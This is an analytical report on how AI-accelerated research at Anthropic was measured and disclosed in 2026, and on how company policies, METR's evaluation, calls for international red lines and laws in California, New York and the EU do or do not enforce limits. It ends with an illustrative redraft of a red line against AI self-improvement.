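| Date in 2026 | Who | Finding on the speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in public | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic, in the private version | Just under 2, and possibly more |
| Early November | Anthropic, in a securities filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
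| November 5 | METR | About 2, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 |
| November 10 | Anthropic, in an amended filing | It has met the threshold, on expectation |

The two August versions gave different impressions of how much Anthropic's research had sped up. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software, but that the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes the private version, which METR read. In it, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would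 have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR's own estimate compares how fast Anthropic's models improved on an index of test scores before and after October 2025. The result falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Most of the tests had clear right answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

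A measurement with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 could not distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so the result depended on who had the burden of proof. If Anthropic had to act unless it could show that progress was below twice the old rate, it had crossed the threshold by the summer. If the burden was on critics to show that progress was above that rate, they could not meet it.

The public could not check either side's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company explains that the redactions remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, since publishing the details could speed up the race. But the redactions also mean that outsiders have to trust METR, which could disclose that they existed but not what they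 removed.

In the November 10 filing, Anthropic based its finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allowed this, and Karnofsky's buffer was meant to let companies act on forecasts. But the policy's wording had covered expected progress since July. In August, Anthropic privately put its speed-up just below two and was about to train better models, so it very likely expected to pass two soon. Under that wording, it had probably met the threshold three months before it announced this.

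The company may have been more careful in November because it was about to sell shares. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a securities filing, but few people could have sued over a risk report.

### What followed the finding

The finding did not lead to a halt. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, and adds that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, condemned the company for racing toward AI that can improve itself.

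Under the pre-2026 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop unless it could show that its safeguards were ready. The new policy required a delay only if the company was ahead and the risk was significant. An outsider could have argued that both were true. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning the race, and Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus. But the decision rested on Anthropic's own judgment, and it judged the risk from its existing models to be low. METR reached the same judgment about the company's July models.

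Anthropic took some steps voluntarily. In September, its chief executive called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On November 30, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

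The 14-day wait is short compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed for a law that would cover everyone. Häggström (2026), a critic who wants development to stop, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that reaching a far more dangerous level might take six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks in all. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected the wait to cost much.

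The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice in a market where companies release new models every few months. Anthropic says it would otherwise have started sooner. But Amodei presented the delay as his own first step toward a law, and the policy neither required it nor stops the company from ending it early. He still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", which is also an if-then commitment but has no threshold or test.

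### Demands addressed to governments

Some scientists have asked governments to set the limits. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signers, urged governments to agree on robustly enforced international red lines by the end of 2026. The organizers suggested possible bans, such as on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy or improve themselves without human permission, but left the final list to governments.

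The call sets a clear deadline but no consequence for missing it. It also doesn't name anyone to decide whether an agreement is strong enough. A government could sign a page of principles in December and say it had met the demand. In early December 2026, no such agreement existed.

The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a conditional ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. It says governments should not lift the ban before there is both broad scientific consensus that such AI will be safe and controllable and strong public support. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, were among the first signers.

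The statement does not say who would decide whether either condition has been met. If 70 percent of AI researchers in a survey thought superintelligence could be made safe, that might count as broad consensus, unless half of them worked for companies that want to build it. A United Nations scientific panel on AI could summarize the evidence, but governments set it up to inform policy, not prescribe it. Public support is easier to measure, though poll results can depend on how the question is worded. A government could use a poll, a referendum or a vote in the legislature, and each might give a different result.

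Someone would also have to decide which projects the ban covers. A company could say that it is only building a slightly better assistant, and each step might look small enough to make that claim seem true. The U.S. government's terminology won't help to draw the line. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump signed an order in September telling the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". Read literally with that usage, the statement would ban all AI, including spam filters.

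No government has adopted the ban. On the day of that order, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", among them outside evaluators and independent oversight boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment but no penalty. The United States also took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help in a crisis but wouldn't restrict what either country builds.

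Some developers have asked for firmer rules than this. In June Anthropic proposed that governments should have the power to block risky models (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, whatever its leaders believe, because commercial incentives push them all to race. A leading company may also gain from a rule that slows its challengers, which is a reason to examine the details of Anthropic's proposals, though such a rule can still be a good one.

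### What the laws make enforceable

Existing laws turn parts of the companies' policies into legal duties. They could require a developer to publish a policy, to follow it, or to stop when a model is too dangerous.

| Law | Publish a policy | Follow it | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No, after amendment |
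| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In summary, with the full text going to regulators | Yes, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue | Regulators can order a model off the European market |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to write down how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own policy or for making misleading claims about following it. In 2023, nobody could have enforced such a promise. But the developer still chooses what its policy says, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains why.

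A law that enforces a company's written promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It gave competition as its reason, and nothing shows that the law played a part, but its lawyers would certainly have known that a promise in the policy was now enforceable. The fines are small, since $1 million is about 0.00005 percent of the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic sought in its prospectus.

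New York's legislature at first went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The amended law drops the ban but still requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

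The European rules come closest to requiring a halt. The code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Its signers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance. The European Commission can question that judgment, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or withdraw it from the market there.

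That power would be less useful against the danger Anthropic announced in November, because a company in San Francisco can speed up its research with a model that it never sells. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not stop a European defense ministry from building a system that companies are forbidden to sell.

### A red line rewritten

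One of the Global Call's suggested red lines would prohibit AI systems that can significantly improve themselves without human authorization. Almost everyone could support this because nearly all of its terms are open to interpretation. A company could say that its staff authorize each training run, even if AI did nearly all the research behind it. A legislature that wanted a firmer rule might write the following, with numbers chosen for illustration.

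| Part | Redraft |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer's models improve at twice the 2018–2024 rate on a named index of test scores, unless the evaluators can show with 90 percent confidence that the true rate is lower |
| Judge | Evaluators whom a regulator appoints and pays from a levy on the industry, with access to unreleased models and unredacted records |
| Deadline | A finding every three months, and compliance within seven days of it |
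| Required restraint | The developer stops using its newest models for AI research and starts no larger training run until the evaluators certify its safeguards |
| Consequence | A fine of 1 percent of worldwide yearly revenue for each week of delay, and an order to cloud companies to cut off computing power for training |

METR's November estimate would have set off this trigger. Its range ran up to 2.9, so no evaluator could have shown that the true rate was below twice the old one. The legislature would have to fix the calculation method beforehand, because a developer facing a halt would prefer the version that includes other companies' models and gives 1.4. It would also have to accept false alarms. If the true figure was 1.1, the law would have stopped a company whose research had hardly sped up.

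The evaluators could not enforce all of this even with full access. They can measure the computing power a training run uses, but they can't see where an idea came from. An engineer could disguise a research problem as a customer's question, put it to the newest model, and use the answer. A developer could also manipulate the index by holding back its best model until after the quarterly finding, or by concentrating on abilities the index measures poorly.

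The law would not apply to a developer in another country unless that country passed a similar one and let inspectors in. It might not apply to the government that passed it either. A defense department could run its own project under a secrecy exemption, and the regulator would have no records to examine. If officials believed a rival was ahead, they could ask the legislature to suspend the law. Congress repealed the cost test for missile defense in a list of repeals, and it could remove this red line the same way.
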